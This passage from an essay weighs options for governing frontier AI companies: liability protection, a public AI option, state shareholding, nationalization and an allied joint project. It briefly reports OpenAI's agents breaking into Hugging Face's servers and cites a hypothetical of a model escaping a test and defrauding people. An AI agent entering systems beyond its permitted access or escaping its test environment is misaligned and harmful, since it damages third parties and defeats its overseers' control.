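Ball defends the legal protection by arguing that nobody sues the phone company when a fraudster makes a call. He adds that only about half of the compensation from injury lawsuits reaches the victims, and that without the protection, randomly chosen jurors would end up writing the first rules for AI.

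The slowness of the courts supports Ball's view, but much of the record supports his critics. Section 230 also began as protection from liability for what users do, and it helped keep cases about platforms away from juries for decades. The protection Ball proposes is narrower, because a company could lose it. More than a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, he also wrote that a developer should probably be liable if a model escapes a test and defrauds people. But the private bodies would compete for developers to certify, and a body known for leniency might attract more of them. The commission would have to notice that leniency, which would require much of the expertise that Ball doubts governments have.

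### A public option

A public option is a government-funded AI service that people can use alongside private ones. Schneier and Nathan Sanders prefer this to seizing healthy companies. They point to Apertus, a language model that Swiss public institutions trained on properly licensed data, using public computers and renewable energy. In another essay, *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, they concede that Apertus doesn't seriously compete with the latest private models on performance, but call it far better on transparency.

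WhatsApp's adoption of Signal's encryption suggests that a small non-commercial service can influence much larger companies. A public chatbot without advertisements might likewise set a standard that private chatbots would have to meet.

The cost of staying near the frontier has grown. The 2023 essay put the cost of one training run at upwards of $100 million. In 2024, Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, projected that a run would cost $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade if trends continued. That is 5% to 50% of the $200 billion that Congress spends on research and development, by Schneier and Sanders's figure. A cheaper public model could still serve schools and small businesses, but even a very good one would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from entering Hugging Face's servers, because people can't protect themselves from that kind of harm by choosing another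 product.

### When the state owns shares

Senator Bernie Sanders proposes that a public fund take half the stock of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The government would get votes and half the seats on each board, so it could block harmful decisions, and the public would share the profits. Schneier and Nathan Sanders support both aims but fear that a government that profits from AI companies would regulate them leniently. They cite Norway, where they think dependence on oil companies has held back climate policy. (Norway has also taxed its oil industry's carbon emissions since 1991, so the example is mixed.)

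How serious the conflict is depends on what officials count. Suppose a safety rule would prevent $12 billion of harm to the public and reduce the companies' value by $10 billion. A government with half the shares would lose $5 billion, so if it counted all the harm it would still adopt the rule. But the loss would appear in the fund's accounts, while the harm would fall on scattered people who might not know its cause. If officials noticed only a third of the harm, or $4 billion:

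with half the shares: $4 billion − $5 billion = −$1 billion, so they reject the rule

with 5% of the shares: $4 billion − $0.5 billion = $3.5 billion, so they adopt it

Governments can have this problem without owning shares. In 2003 an Illinois judge told the tobacco company Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before appealing a verdict. More than 30 state attorneys general asked for a smaller bond because they feared the company would miss the payments it owed their states under the 1998 settlement. Meta now owes most states yearly payments for a decade. Taxes on data centres, which Schneier and Sanders suggest instead, would also give the state income that grows with the industry.

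OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government 5% of its shares. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, warns that AI companies may see a small public stake as political insurance. He would put such stakes in a separate fund with little or no voting power, and rule out any exemption from competition law, liability or safety rules. That would reduce the conflict of interest but leave the managers in charge, so the public would share in the profits without gaining more say over whether a company tests its agents safely.

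### Nationalization

Full public ownership would address the cases in the record where owners' profits outweighed other people's safety. It would end the incentive to increase advertising revenue, and the risk of a rival releasing a model first would matter less if the state owned both companies.

Robodebt and the collection of phone records count against nationalizing AI laboratories, and so does Myanmar, where officials used Facebook to deny atrocities. Nationalization would also make the government the laboratories' owner, customer and regulator. When Microsoft's security failed, an official board could publish a harsh review partly because the government did not own Microsoft. The Trump administration later disbanded that board, and nationalized laboratories would answer to the same kind of administration. Congressional oversight might help, but it did not stop an official from misleading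 a Senate committee about the phone records.

### One project with allies

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) considers a joint project in which the US government, allied democracies and the leading Western companies would share the cost and train the most advanced models at shared, well-guarded sites. The closest precedent Belfield gives is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with its allies and a private contractor. That program became notorious for delays and overspending.

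He compares this project with private and national ones on seven criteria. A project should be legitimate, meaning that people widely accept it as fair and share in the benefits. It should be secure against theft, and safe in that it releases nothing before rigorous testing. A non-adversarial project avoids a reckless race, and a peaceful one doesn't provoke other states into conflict. Those running it should be unlikely to misuse it, especially against democracy. And it has to be feasible. Belfield puts the three in this order:

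| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Allied | National | Private |
| Safe | Allied | National | Private |
| Secure | National | Allied | Private |
| Non-adversarial | Allied | Private | National |
| Peaceful | Allied | Private | National |
| Unlikely to be misused | Allied | Private | National |
| Feasible | Private | National | Allied |

These ranks are one researcher's judgments, and Belfield says the field has no consensus. They also don't show how far apart the options are, so the best and middle options may be nearly equal or very different. The table is useful mainly for showing which criteria an argument depends on. Belfield ranks national projects above private ones on three criteria and below them on four, so someone who accepted every rank could still choose either, depending on which criteria mattered most to them. Two of the four, non-adversarial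 and peaceful, largely concern how other countries would react, and counting them as one would leave each option ahead on three.

The record supports some ranks better than others. Microsoft's lost key and the companies' poor scores on protecting model weights fit private companies' low rank on security, although Snowden's leaks showed that state agencies lose secrets too. The government's treatment of Anthropic fits national projects' low rank on misuse. The platforms' history doesn't show whether an allied project would be peaceful, since nobody has tried one. Such a project has probably become less feasible since Belfield wrote. It would require allies to jointly run the world's most sensitive computers, and Washington's entry ban on a former EU commissioner makes that cooperation harder.

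In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organization, considered the related question of whether to merge Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. They tentatively opposed merging, mainly because one project would concentrate power far more than several would. They thought a merger would reduce racing among the Western projects but might speed up the race with China, and that it was unclear whether secrets would be safer. Governments could still combine several well-regulated companies later if the danger grew, but breaking up a single project would be much harder once its leaders controlled the best AI in the world.
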